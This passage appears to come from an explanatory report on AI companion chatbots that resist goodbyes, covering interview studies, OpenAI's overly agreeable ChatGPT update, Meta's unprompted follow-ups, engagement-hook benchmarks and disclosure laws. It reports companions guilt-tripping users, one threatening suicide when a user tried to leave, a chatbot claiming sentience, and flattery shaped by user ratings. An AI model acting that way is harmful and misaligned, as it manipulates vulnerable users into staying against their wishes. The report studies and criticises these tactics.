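For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such relationships between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Participants described companions that ended every turn with another question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

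Another woman tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it replied with a threat of suicide. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the reply frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. A third participant was visiting her boyfriend when she got messages on her phone asking why she was with someone else.

These accounts suggest that guilt could matter more in a long relationship than it did in the experiments. One participant kept reassuring a companion that repeatedly questioned whether she loved him. But Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and approached some who had already posted about theirs, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

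Chat records are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50 percent longer. Either the user or the chatbot could have sent the romantic messages, and people already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer.

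### How a chatbot can come to prolong conversations

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the companion apps reply as they do. A developer may have told the model to keep people talking, or training may have rewarded replies that did so. The model may also be imitating the human writing it learned from, in which friends and lovers urge each other to stay. No study appears to have tested which of these explanations holds for any of the apps in the audit.

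People outside the company can write a chatbot's instructions. Another user created the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The threat may therefore have come from the model playing that part, without the company trying to keep the user.

A company can also end up with such replies if it picks model versions by how much people use them. Suppose 25 of every 100 conversations end with a goodbye, and a new version adds a hint that produces 3.4 extra messages each time. That makes 85 more messages per 100 conversations. If people normally send 20 messages in a conversation, use rises by about 4 percent. The company might launch the new version because of that gain, without anyone reading the goodbyes.

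The best-documented case of training on users' reactions is ChatGPT, which an April 2025 update made excessively agreeable. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The problem isn't limited to systems that learn from watch time or clicks, because even when people rate answers explicitly, they can sincerely approve of a flattering one that does them no good.

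Return visits also seem to have influenced which version OpenAI released. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and described the model as "too eager to keep the conversation going". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled it after tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

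OpenAI has since withdrawn the update and changed how it uses feedback. The case shows that users' ratings can help make a chatbot too agreeable, and the Times report suggests that a company can give more weight to how often users return than to staff objections. Neither shows that ChatGPT discouraged users from ending conversations.

### Policies for letting people go

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time spent in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

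That policy removes one reason to prolong a conversation but leaves a reason to encourage the next one. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that ran on ChatGPT. When he left for school, it told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. A reply like this lets the person leave but makes them more likely to return. Some users will welcome it, while others may feel obliged to come back.

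OpenAI also introduced break reminders for long sessions. A pop-up reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which mentions stopping. The announcement was published the day the reminders launched, so it contains no data on their effect. The Chinese video platform's sleep campaign showed that a reminder may not reduce use.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company intends its Claude models to behave. Like OpenAI's post, it is evidence of what a developer intends, and only tests can show how the models behave.

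In mid-2025, Meta was reportedly testing chatbots that send people unprompted messages about earlier conversations after they have left. The aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention", according to documents from a data-labelling contractor described in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. A bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could send only one follow-up, The Decoder reports. If the person didn't answer, the bot would stop, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

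Meta's limit of one unanswered message is stricter than the rules many apps use for push notifications. Duolingo, for instance, keeps sending reminders for a week. But Meta's limit comes from leaked documents about a test, so it may not be what the bots follow now. The limit is also the same for someone who drifted away and someone who said goodbye for good.

The companion system studied in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) limited unprompted messages when earlier ones had gone unanswered or a conversation had just closed. It generated about 56,000 possible messages and sent fewer than 1 percent of them. People answered about a fifth of the sent messages within an hour. Most of the blocked messages repeated a recent theme. The limit for unanswered messages applied in 4.4 percent of evaluations, and the limit for recently closed conversations applied in 0.1 percent, perhaps because that situation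 was rare. The low response rate suggests that even heavily filtered messages often arrive when people don't want to talk.

### What tests of current models measure

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark that comes closest to testing these policies. It tested 26 language models with 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model judged the replies against nine requirements, including one against "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages a return visit or fosters dependence beyond what the user asked for.

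Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after publishing its constitution, used hooks in 36 percent of the relevant checks. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of any model. The best and worst models differed by more than 50 percentage points on every requirement but one, so hooks are avoidable in chatbots.

Huang and colleagues selected messages that had led at least one of three older models to break the requirement, so the 36 percent doesn't mean that Claude used hooks in a third of ordinary conversations. The verdicts on hooks were also unusually sensitive to wording, and slightly rephrasing the user's message changed 14 of 36. Human raters agreed with each other on 95 percent of the examples of hooks. The main judge agreed with them on 82.5 percent, and GPT-5.4, one of the alternative judges, on only 57.5 percent.

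The researchers also sent each message without the background instructions that companies add in their apps, so ChatGPT or a companion app could behave differently from the underlying model. The main test covers only the first reply in a conversation, when few people are trying to leave.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce one-sided attachment, uses longer conversations. But its simulated users are instructed to keep pushing for closeness even when the chatbot suggests talking to real people, and to end the conversation early only as a last resort. The benchmark therefore tests whether a chatbot can hold a boundary with an insistent user, but it can't show what the chatbot does when the user wants to stop.

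### Laws that mostly require disclosure

Lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, hundreds in all, according to Karpas. California, New York and Connecticut are among the states that have proposed or enacted rules for AI companions. Most of the bills rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot.

Disclosure addresses a real problem, since failing to reveal that they were AI was among the most common violations by the 26 models that Huang and colleagues tested, occurring in 63 percent of the relevant checks. But disclosure probably does little about manipulative goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues told their participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI companion, and the tactics still worked. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very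 few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. No published study appears to show whether the new laws have changed how long people stay.

Existing consumer law may apply more broadly. De Freitas and colleagues argue, based on their own reading of the law, that the tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s description of dark patterns and the kinds of manipulation covered by the EU's AI Act. Chen and Hiniker recount that the FTC has already acted against the dating company Match Group, which used people's hopes of a relationship to bring them back by sending misleading notifications that someone was interested in them. The company is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation.

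A more direct rule could require a companion to accept a goodbye in its first reply, and regulators could test compliance by sending scripted goodbyes like those in the audit. The rule would need an exception for goodbyes that suggest someone may be about to harm themselves. The chatbot should respond to that before letting the conversation end.
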